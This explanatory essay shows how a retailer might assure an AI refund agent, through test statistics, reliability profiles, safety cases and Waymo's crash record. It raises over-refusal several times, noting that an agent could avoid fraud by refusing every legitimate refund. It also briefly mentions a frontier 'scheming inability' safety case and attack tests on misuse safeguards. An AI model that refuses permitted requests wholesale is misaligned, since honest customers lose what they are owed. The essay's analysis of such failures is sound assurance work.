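The retailer can easily tell 200 errors a day from 2,000. These are error rates of 2% and 20%, so it would expect about two failures or about 20 in 100 randomly chosen requests, and would be very unlikely to confuse the two. If it tested 2,000 requests and found 40 failures, it could put the true rate between roughly 1.4% and 2.7%. For common errors, testing takes little effort and gives a much better answer than an audit could.

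If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. An agent with the same average success rate but perfectly consistent outcomes on each task would pass all five attempts on 90% of tasks and fail all five on the rest.

The difference matters because customers can ask again. Suppose the agent refuses a false claim 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. A fraudster who submits the claim five times then has a 41% chance of getting paid at least once. If the agent always gave the same answer to the same claim, resubmitting it would not help.

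Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. The earlier calculation for 1,000 clean tests works for any number *n*. If *p* is the failure rate, set the chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, showing at 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than one request in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, the figure given earlier. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

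The rule depends on several assumptions, and a vendor could easily break any of them:

- The tests are a random sample of the requests the agent will meet. Fraudsters undermine this assumption because they choose whichever requests work.
- The tests are independent. If a vendor writes 300 requests and rewords each one a hundred times, it has something closer to 300 tests than 30,000.
- Whoever marks the tests catches every failure. If the marker misses half of them, 30,000 apparently clean runs only support a claim of fewer than two failures in 10,000.
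- The agent stays the same. After a change of model or instructions, the old runs describe a different deployment.

Marking is likely to cost more than running the tests. At two minutes per conversation, a person would need 1,000 hours to mark 30,000 of them. The retailer has about 300,000 requests a month to draw on, but it can't simply replay them. Each customer's replies depended on what the employee had just said, so a test needs simulated customers, as in τ-bench. The employees also made mistakes, so someone would have to check their decisions before using them as an answer key.

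A sensible retailer might require 30,000 clean runs only for failures it can't reverse or tolerate, such as sending one customer's address to another. For small errors in the amount, it might accept a measured rate of 1%.

### What development teams do

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, which the paper defines as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions of an agent in live use. The other five teams built their own, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

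Human checking was the most common evaluation method. Of the 31 survey respondents who answered the question, 74% used it, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people review some of its work. Some had experts check low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest.

The teams had practical reasons for testing so little. Public data is scarce in regulated fields, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One team's clients each had their own tools and local dialogue, so no single test would suit them all. When an agent works on insurance approvals, an error may not be clear until somebody loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed. Teams partly compensated by giving their agents less freedom, and 68% of the surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped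 in.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through professional networks, and the teams reported on their own work, so the percentages, which date from 2025, are rough. But even if they were exact, the refund agent would lack the safeguard that most of these teams used, because nobody approves its refunds below $200. The retailer therefore needs better evidence before launch than those teams had.

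### Outside testers in Singapore

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes what happened when companies brought in outside testers. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, brought together 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications, or were about to, with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot's rules closely match the view in this section. The testing firm had to be independent of whoever built or deployed the application, test the application as well as the underlying model, and measure behaviour rather than compliance with a process.

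The testers struggled most to find good questions. In 13 of the 17 cases, the participants named test data as a challenge. Changi General Hospital had past patient records, but experts had to annotate some of them again before testers could use them in automated tests. For Changi Airport's chatbot, the testing firm Guardrails AI invented types of customer and used a language model to generate many unusual questions these customers might ask.

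The participants also had to decide what counted as a failure. The hospital's application summarises medical reports, and a standard quality score gives equal weight to every important fact in the source. But a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy summary could make the whole summary worthless. A refund agent's reply could likewise be polite, complete and correct except for the amount. The airport tracked false refusals, which are questions the chatbot should have answered but refused. The retailer also needs to track these, because an agent could avoid paying fraudulent claims by refusing every refund, including legitimate ones.

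Some testers also checked intermediate steps. At the hospital, the testing firm Softserve compared the facts the application had extracted with the correct ones. It then ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. This helps locate faults and provides a second check on the final answer. The retailer could check whether the agent looked up the order before it paid, because an agent that skips this step may still sometimes guess correctly.

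Nearly every tester used a language model as a judge, and most compared its scores with those of human experts. The accounting firm PwC warns in a guest article that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family as the model being tested, though PwC hadn't seen this in its own work.

Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, while two used tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. If a system passes all 300 of its test cases, its failure rate is probably below about 1%, which for the retailer would still allow 100 failures a day. Even specialists can get this arithmetic wrong. Catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. A co-founder of Guardrails AI put the number at about 10,000 in a guest article, but that many prompts would catch the failure only about 63% of the time.

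The organisers chose not to see the test results, so the pilot provides no evidence about whether the 17 applications were reliable or whether the testers found faults that the companies would have missed. It does provide good evidence about how outside testers work and what gets in their way. The foundation and its parent have continued to match companies with testers since July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

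### A draft Agent Reliability Profile

A good test result is hard to use if the reader can't tell which version of the agent was tested or under what conditions. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard form for recording these details. They wrote it for banks and other financial firms but think the approach could work elsewhere. Their working draft comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Hsu is a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main US bank regulators.

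A Profile makes one bounded claim, that a particular deployment works reliably within a stated operating boundary. Four "axes" set the boundary: how much the agent does on its own, where it operates, what it may and may not do, and which controls surround it. For the refund agent, a Profile might look like this:

| Part of the Profile | Possible entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T3: handles whole requests and passes uncertain ones to an employee |
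| Operating domain | Refund requests from this retailer's customers under its current returns policy |
| Permitted actions | Read orders and the policy, write to the customer, refund the card that paid |
| Prohibited actions | Refund more than $200, pay any other card, change its own limits |
| Control envelope | $200 limit in the payment software, restricted access to customer records, a log of every tool call |
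| Minimum results | No attempt to pay another card, no disclosure of another customer's data |
| Validity | One month, or until the model, tools, policy or controls change |

The autonomy tiers run from T0, for agents that can only read or suggest, to T4, for agents that act without anyone's approval at the time. The tier depends on what people do in practice. At T2, a person approves every important action, but the deployment counts as T3 if the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex. The draft also sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. A refund would probably fall under "move funds", which the draft treats as irreversible.

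A test can disprove each part of the claim. The claim about actions fails if the agent's login lets it do something on the prohibited list. The claim about controls fails if a control exists in the documents but not in the running system. The minimum results, which the draft calls "floors", are pass-or-fail, and one failure blocks the Profile regardless of the agent's average score. This would prevent an average like the 0.992 safety score from obscuring four serious violations.

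A Profile also expires. In the draft's two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that triages financial-crime alerts, the Profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Every Profile lists the changes that would void it or require new tests, such as a new kind of action or the removal of an important control.

The evidence behind a Profile is graded at one of three levels. At Level 1 ("Asserted"), the institution compiles the Profile from its documents and settings, and a named owner signs it, but nobody runs the agent. At Level 2 ("Validated"), the institution tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3 ("Verified"), a qualified independent assessor runs those tests. Each axis gets its own level, and the lowest of the four is the headline level, so strong evidence about the controls can't make up for weak evidence about autonomy. An institution can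 separately have an assessor run the agent in a shared environment with hidden, changing scenarios. This test allows comparison between institutions but adds no assurance about how the agent behaves in production.

Someone who thinks only measured behaviour counts would give Level 1 little weight, since it is close to a questionnaire. Level 1 can still reveal useful conflicts, such as when a policy promises read-only access but the agent's login allows changes. Levels 2 and 3 are much nearer to what the retailer needs, though so far they are only a design. One early goal of the project is to find out whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words.

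The draft also doesn't say how many times testers should repeat a test when an agent's behaviour varies or its errors could be serious. This makes the floors weaker than they look, because "No disclosure of another customer's data" means only that testers saw no disclosure in the runs they did. If they did 300 runs, a Level 3 Profile would be compatible with almost 100 disclosures a day.

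## The case for a written safety case

Suppose the refund vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a clean SOC 2 report and the results of 3,000 test conversations. People who favour safety cases would say that the retailer still has no good reason to switch the agent on. The certificate covers the vendor's processes, and the results cover only past test conversations. Somebody has to explain why this evidence makes it likely that the agent will do well enough with this retailer's customers next month. Often the person who signs the contract has an explanation in mind but hasn't written it down. A safety case is a written explanation that other people can check for mistakes.

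A written safety case makes the vendor define what it means for the system to work well enough. It starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, whereas a vendor can publish dozens of test scores without making any such claim.

### Origins in British industry

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). The regulator now set a goal and the operator had to argue that its plant met it, whereas operators previously had to comply with detailed rules. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a plant know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules soon fall behind in a fast-changing industry. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways did so after the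 King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident. High-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017.

The point about slow rules applies at least as well to AI, since a detailed rule for today's refund agents would probably not fit next year's. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases improve safety. They also acknowledge that the method can become a paperwork exercise, a danger that a review highlighted after the RAF lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

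### A small case for the refund agent

Most safety cases consist of claims, evidence and arguments, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that connects the two, explaining why someone who accepts the evidence should also accept the claim.

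Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing all this as a tree, with a different shape for each part. A small case for the refund agent, with invented figures, might contain the following:

| Part | Shape in GSN | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim ("goal") | Rectangle | Wrongful refunds will cost the retailer less than $100,000 a month |
| Context | Rounded box | This retailer's customers, its current returns policy, and a $200 limit in the payment software |
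| Strategy | Parallelogram | Add up the losses from honest requests, fraud and faulty updates |
| Subclaim on honest requests | Rectangle | Mistakes cost less than $60,000 a month |
| Subclaim on fraud | Rectangle | Fraud costs at most $20,000 a month |
| Subclaim on updates | Rectangle | Faulty updates cost at most $20,000 a month |
| Evidence ("solution") | Circle | Test results, fraud records, release records |
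| Assumption | Oval | Customers will behave next month as they did last year |

For honest requests, the evidence is the vendor's test, in which the agent issued six wrongful refunds in 3,000 conversations modelled on past requests. The true rate is therefore below 0.4% at 95% confidence, which means fewer than 1,200 wrongful refunds among 300,000 requests a month. If they average $50 each, the retailer loses less than $60,000 a month.

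The fraud subclaim doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. The retailer has never recorded more than 100 fraudulent requests in a month. Even if the agent approved all 100 and paid the full $200 on each, the loss would be $20,000.

The vendor gives each new version 100 requests and checks every refund before letting it handle more. A version that approved every request at the refund limit would cost $20,000 before somebody stopped it. The vendor also has to assume it will release at most one such version a month.

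A reviewer now looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. The defeater she finds is that the company supplying the language model can change it without telling the vendor. The changed model would not go through the 100-request trial, because the vendor hasn't released anything. If it approved every request at the limit, the retailer would lose $2 million in a day, or 20 times what the top claim allows for a month.

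All the evidence is still true. An auditor would find that every release went through the trial, and further tests of the current model wouldn't reveal the problem. The mistake is inferring that faulty updates do little harm because every release goes through the trial, and it's much easier to spot once somebody has written that inference down.

In Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's stricter version of the method, an unanswered doubt (a "defeater") about a claim leaves that claim and every claim above it unsupported. The developer must then refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

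The refund vendor can't refute this doubt, so it changes the product. It negotiates a contract for a fixed, dated version of the model, and its software checks the version label before each request. If the label changes, employees handle the requests until the new version has passed the trial. The vendor adds a subclaim to the safety case that no model handles ordinary requests before its trial, and cites the contract and a test of the label check as evidence.

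The reviewer may reply that the supplier could change the model without changing the label. The vendor might then cap total daily refunds in the payment software, which would limit the loss whatever caused it.

### AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method starts with what could go wrong in the whole system and works down to what the model must do. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Developers end each stage by filling in a ready-made argument pattern, so they write the safety case while they build the component.

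Much of the work is translating requirements into ones that a model can be tested against. A driverless car might need to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away, "in their correct position", which is too vague to test. In the guidance's example, the developers instead require that no box the model draws around a pedestrian be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. They then have to argue that this rule is strict enough for the car, that the training images suit it, and that the finished model meets it. If the model fails, they may have to revisit the data or the rule.

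A written safety case takes a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

Habli and colleagues describe a case where the tracing helped. Researchers had trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A sudden large change of dose can harm the patient, so the researchers checked for that hazard. The model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. The researchers added a penalty for large changes, gave the model the relative change in dose as an input, and retrained it. The figure fell to 8%, which is still more than double the clinicians' rate, so a safety case could not claim that the model matches clinicians on this hazard.

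AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the wider system's safety requirements as given. It is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. The refund vendor licensed a language model and never saw the training data, so it couldn't complete AMLAS's data stage. It could still use the method to turn "don't refund fraudsters" into a requirement it could test.

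### The BIG argument

The BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") is York's attempt to cover the rest of the system. It links four arguments:

- An ethics argument asks whether the people affected share the benefits and risks fairly.
- A system argument covers the hazards of the whole product in its setting, including what happens when it leaves its operating domain (the conditions it is meant to work in).
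- A purpose-specific model argument, which follows AMLAS, covers models that developers trained for one job.
- A general-purpose model argument covers models such as the one inside the refund agent.

The ethics argument reveals a gap in the small case above. An agent could satisfy the case's top claim by refusing every refund, which would benefit the retailer and leave honest customers to bear all the cost. The case therefore needs a second top claim that limits wrongful refusals.

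In one of Habli and colleagues' examples, a satellite system for detecting wildfires must find 95% of the active fires its instrument captures, because a missed fire can spread. It must also raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month, because firefighters sent to the wrong place can't fight a real fire.

The weakest part of the refund agent's safety case is likely to be the general-purpose model argument. The vendor has to rely on whatever the AI company discloses, and Habli and colleagues say that research on these arguments is at an early stage and hasn't yet had independent scrutiny. Their paper provides a structure and examples of its parts, but no complete case for a working product, and they call for more such cases.

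### Templates, and a test on government tenders

Few buyers have anyone who can write a safety case from scratch. *A Structured Approach* draws on 112 studies to produce reusable templates, plus four patterns for common problems with AI. The patterns cover risks that developers discover only through testing, tasks with no known right answer, systems that keep changing, and systems that must stay within numerical limits.

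The paper uses a government pilot to illustrate the pattern for tasks without a right answer. Two people normally score each bid for a public contract, and the pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o. Nobody can look up the correct score, so the top claim is that a human and an AI together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two humans. Both kinds of pair scored 200 synthetic tenders. The human-AI pairs were inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the human pairs 3.0%, both below the 5% limit the team had set in advance. The paper concludes that the government can safely adopt the system.

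That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong if, for example, both favour polished writing over a better offer. If the percentages count tenders, the gap between 2.8% and 3.0% is less than half a tender in 200. The top claim also covers safety and fairness, but the published figures measure only consistency. The evidence fits a narrower claim much better, that the new pairs are about as consistent as the old ones on synthetic tenders. The case's structure does make these problems easy to find.

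The retailer might also want to make a comparative claim, such as "no more wrongful refunds than our staff made", but it would first have to find out how many its staff made. *A Structured Approach* reports that studies often claim a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. It also found that at most about 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release.

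### Driverless cars

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a developer's safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and to cover one particular use and setting. It defines "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk level determined in the safety case itself. What counts as acceptable therefore depends heavily on who writes the case and who challenges it.

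Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has published more than most companies about how it builds its safety case. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues give the top goal as "absence of unreasonable risk". They group hazards by whether they come from the vehicle and its equipment, how it drives, or the running of the service, such as remote assistance. The case covers the whole taxi service because they think a thorough assessment is possible only at that level.

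Waymo states the claims in its safety case in plain-language tables and checks the case in three ways. Reviewers work down from the top to judge whether the argument is credible, and up from the bottom to judge whether the evidence is credible. They also check whether people do what the documents describe. Favarò and colleagues call their paper "a methods paper, not a results paper". It explains how Waymo argues for safety but doesn't show whether the company met its own targets.

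*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) adds the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a new release is ready. One checks the car's response to other road users' dangerous moves against a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver. Another compares predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, with a human benchmark. A third covers needless stops and stranded cars, since a car that never moved would do well on collisions alone. These failures resemble the refund agent's wrongful refusals.

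The safety case has to explain why a release that passes the criteria is safe enough, and test whether Waymo's staff apply them rigorously. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can currently add up all the risks into one complete figure, so Waymo combines several kinds of evidence and relies partly on judgment. They publish no numerical targets and want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks later. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build a case for deployment. Outsiders can learn more about how safe the cars are from Waymo's crash record than from its safety case.

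### Health software in England

In England, both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the hospital or other organisation that deploys it must write a clinical safety case report. The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the deploying organisation. Each must also keep a log of hazards to patients, reduce the risks, and have a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, to oversee the work.

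A hospital can use the manufacturer's safety case as a starting point, but some hazards arise only from how its own staff work. Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care. Officially, nurses should have a written prescription before giving an intravenous drug, but in an emergency they may give it on a doctor's verbal instruction, and the doctor writes the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first could delay urgent treatment. A manufacturer that had read only the official procedure could easily miss this hazard, which the nurses could readily point out.

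The same division would suit the refund agent. The vendor can argue that the product follows whatever returns policy it receives, but only the retailer can argue that its employees loaded the right policy. Only those employees know about the exceptions they have always made for regular customers.

### Frontier models

Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models started as proposals. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the AI would behave well even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Also in 2024, Buhl and colleagues explained in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case consists of scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and described how developers and governments could use one.

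Developers have since begun to publish attempts at safety cases. Anthropic released preliminary sketches, and Google DeepMind released the "scheming inability" case whose outside reviewers couldn't tell what the term "AI model" included. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues published an example case for safeguards against misuse, which combines threat models, attack tests and the developer's incident response plans. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and the evaluation group METR has reviewed some of the reports' findings.

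These documents are of limited use to the retailer because they concern catastrophes that a model might cause or assist in anywhere, and contain little about any one deployment. The four kinds of argument still help show what the refund case relies on. The agent can plainly issue wrongful refunds, so the case cannot rest on inability. The payment limit and the 100-request trial are controls, while the subclaim about honest requests depends on the agent behaving well.

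### How much confidence a case deserves

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees mostly relied on having colleagues review the case, looking for defeaters and comparing it with checklists. They were wary of quantitative methods, with some reason, since Graydon and Holloway had tried to reproduce the worked examples behind several of them and had mostly failed or got implausible results.

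A vendor may still want to put a probability on the whole case, so that it knows when it has done enough. The simplest method is to estimate the probability of each subclaim and multiply them. Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part claims that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. With made-up but plausible probabilities for these steps and the assumptions behind them, the product was about 17%. To reach 95%, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify figures that high.

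The method can also give a thorough case a lower score than a sketchy one, because each extra subclaim that is in any doubt lowers the product.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) points out that multiplication is valid only if the subclaims are independent. They often aren't. In the cyberattack example, the same team and budget might support all three steps. In the refund case, the subclaims on honest requests and fraud both assume that customers will behave as they did last year.

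Suppose a reviewer gives each of the three refund subclaims a probability of 95%. Multiplying the three gives 0.95³, or about 86%. This is too low if the shared assumption is the only reason to doubt the subclaims on honest requests and fraud, because those two are then true or false together. The probability that both hold is 95%, so the probability for the whole case is 0.95², or about 90%.

It is safer to add up the doubts. If three subclaims each have a 5% chance of being false, those chances add up to 15%, so the top claim has a probability of at least 85%. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this method too, but the lower bound holds without it, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

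Shared assumptions do more damage where one safeguard backs up another. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes "complementary" arguments, which need all their subclaims, from "alternative" ones, in which each subclaim gives some support by itself. Suppose the retailer adds a second AI agent to check the first one's refunds, and each misses 5% of fraudulent requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of fraudulent requests get past both. If both run on the same language model and the same wording fools both, 5% get through, which is 20 times the estimate that assumes independence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar warning about robots, whose backup components may share software or a power supply.

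Reviewers can also forget to count the assumption at all. Suppose a reviewer takes it for granted that customers won't change, and on that basis gives each refund subclaim 99%. The product is a reassuring 97%. If *A* is the assumption and *S*₁ to *S*₃ are the subclaims, she should have calculated:

P(*A* and all three subclaims) = P(*A*) × P(*S*₁ | *A*) × P(*S*₂ | *A*) × P(*S*₃ | *A*)

This treats the subclaims as independent once *A* is settled. If *A* has a probability of 80%, the result is 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78%. The top claim might still come true if customers did change, but the case would give the retailer no reason to expect it.

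The remedy is to state the assumption as a separate claim, count it once, and ask for evidence. This assumption is hard to support before launch because fraudsters have never dealt with this agent, and nobody knows how many will try to defraud it once they hear that a machine is approving the refunds.

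## The case for judging by results in use

After a month of live use, the retailer will know far more about how many people try to defraud its agent. Supporters of judging by results think such results are the only proof that nobody can write in advance. Before release, a vendor can shape its policies, tests and arguments to impress a buyer, but it has much less control over the next month's complaints and losses. Supporters also want somebody to be liable for those losses, because a vendor that pays for bad results has a reason to look for them.

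The refund agent would produce evidence quickly, since it handles 30,000 requests from real customers and fraudsters in three days. The retailer still has to find out which decisions were wrong. Warehouse staff will notice a box of bricks returned in place of a product, but wrongful refusals often leave no trace, so employees could re-examine a random 100 decisions a day, including refusals.

Driverless cars show how well this approach can work, because crashes leave records and one company, Waymo, publishes its mileage.

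### How many miles it takes

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Its benchmarks were the rates for American drivers in 2013, per 100 million miles:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
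|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row uses the rule of three again. For the second row, the random error in a count of *x* deaths is about √*x*, so a margin of 20% requires 1.96/√*x* = 0.2, or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, it would take 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

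The third row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If *H* is the human rate and *λ* the car's true rate, the distance is:

miles = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*))²

The mileage needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two rates, so a small improvement takes far more driving to prove than a large one. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower, proving it would take 215 billion miles.

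A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test-driving before release, and that some uncertainty would remain even with simulation and other methods. On this reasoning, part of the proof has to come from use. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

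### Waymo's record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The published differences work out to about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and about three serious ones instead of 58. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in serious crashes, even with a count as small as three. The 95% interval for that count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below 58.

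Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the counties where it operates. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, its injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

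Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A driverless car that has a collision after 100 miles has the same rate of crashed vehicles. Comparing it with one crash in 200 miles would make the driverless car look twice as dangerous.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, checked the record independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that a reasonable person would have, or might have, told the police about 22% of them. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries.

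The two studies agree much more closely on the conclusion than on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo's study uses a baseline of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes and its weighting towards busy streets probably account for much of the difference. The IIHS study left out minor incidents, so its crash rate for Waymo's vehicles is also lower, and the estimated reductions are closer, at 90% and 76%. Combining a crash rate from one study with a baseline from the other could therefore give a misleading estimate.

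### Compared with whom?

Waymo's baseline includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that it therefore reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could, and that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers travel. A rough check suggests that including these drivers in the baseline can't explain the whole result. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the data Kalra and Paddock used. Removing 41% of the baseline's 58 serious crashes leaves 34, and Waymo's three is still about 91% fewer.

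Open Plans, a New York campaign group, objects that robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers. According to its report, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, the city's for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than its average driver. The report found that Waymo's cars had about a third as many injury crashes per mile as the for-hire fleet, but Gothamist reports that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times the fleet's.

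Comparing robotaxis with the drivers they would replace is sensible, but this comparison is weak because it sets Waymo's driving in other cities against taxis in New York. Waymo has also had so few serious crashes that one or two more or fewer could change the ratio a lot. A co-author of the New York research says Waymo's cars "just haven't driven enough". Waymo also says it has driven too few miles for a reliable result on deaths alone.

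Injury counts are also harder to compare because 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS analysis involved an empty car, with no occupants to injure. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, however, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains. In the IIHS sample, Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, and Waymo had 64. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts do not show which was safer. A company with poor results can also withhold whatever it isn't required to report, so a buyer who judges by results needs a right to data on total use, such as miles driven, as well as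 on incidents.

### A good average and a specific fault

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction-zone incidents. It then also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The California halt was its second on the state's freeways that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

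The 82% figure is consistent with this, since it covers only surface streets and counts only crashes with injuries. Even a study that included freeways might miss the fault. Suppose a car meets a freeway closure once every 100,000 miles and drives into one closure in ten. It would then make one incursion per million miles. If one incursion in 100 injured somebody, the fault would add 0.01 to Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 per million miles, which is too little to notice.

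The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answers critics who cite mistakes no human would make by asking how often such mistakes happen. That's the right question for a city deciding whether to allow the cars at all, but the department had a narrower decision to make. Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones after the company took corrective action, and because the cars run the same software, more incursions were likely. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction applies only to freeways and lasts until Waymo corrects the problem. It therefore keeps most of the benefit of the cars' good average safety record.

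The retailer could face a similar choice. Its agent might make fewer mistakes than its staff did and still pay every customer who attaches a forged courier email. That fault could be worse than one that appears in construction zones, because fraudsters would tell each other about it and the agent's average error rate would rise within days. The retailer should send requests with courier emails to employees and let the agent handle the rest.

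### Who pays for a wrong answer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy page ruled out claims made afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

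A retailer could be held liable, as Air Canada was, if its agent promised a refund that its returns policy didn't allow. But one small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and most customers won't sue over such a small sum. The tribunal also found Air Canada negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that could show careful testing might have had a better defence, so even when a case starts from a bad result, the court may consider how the system was tested.

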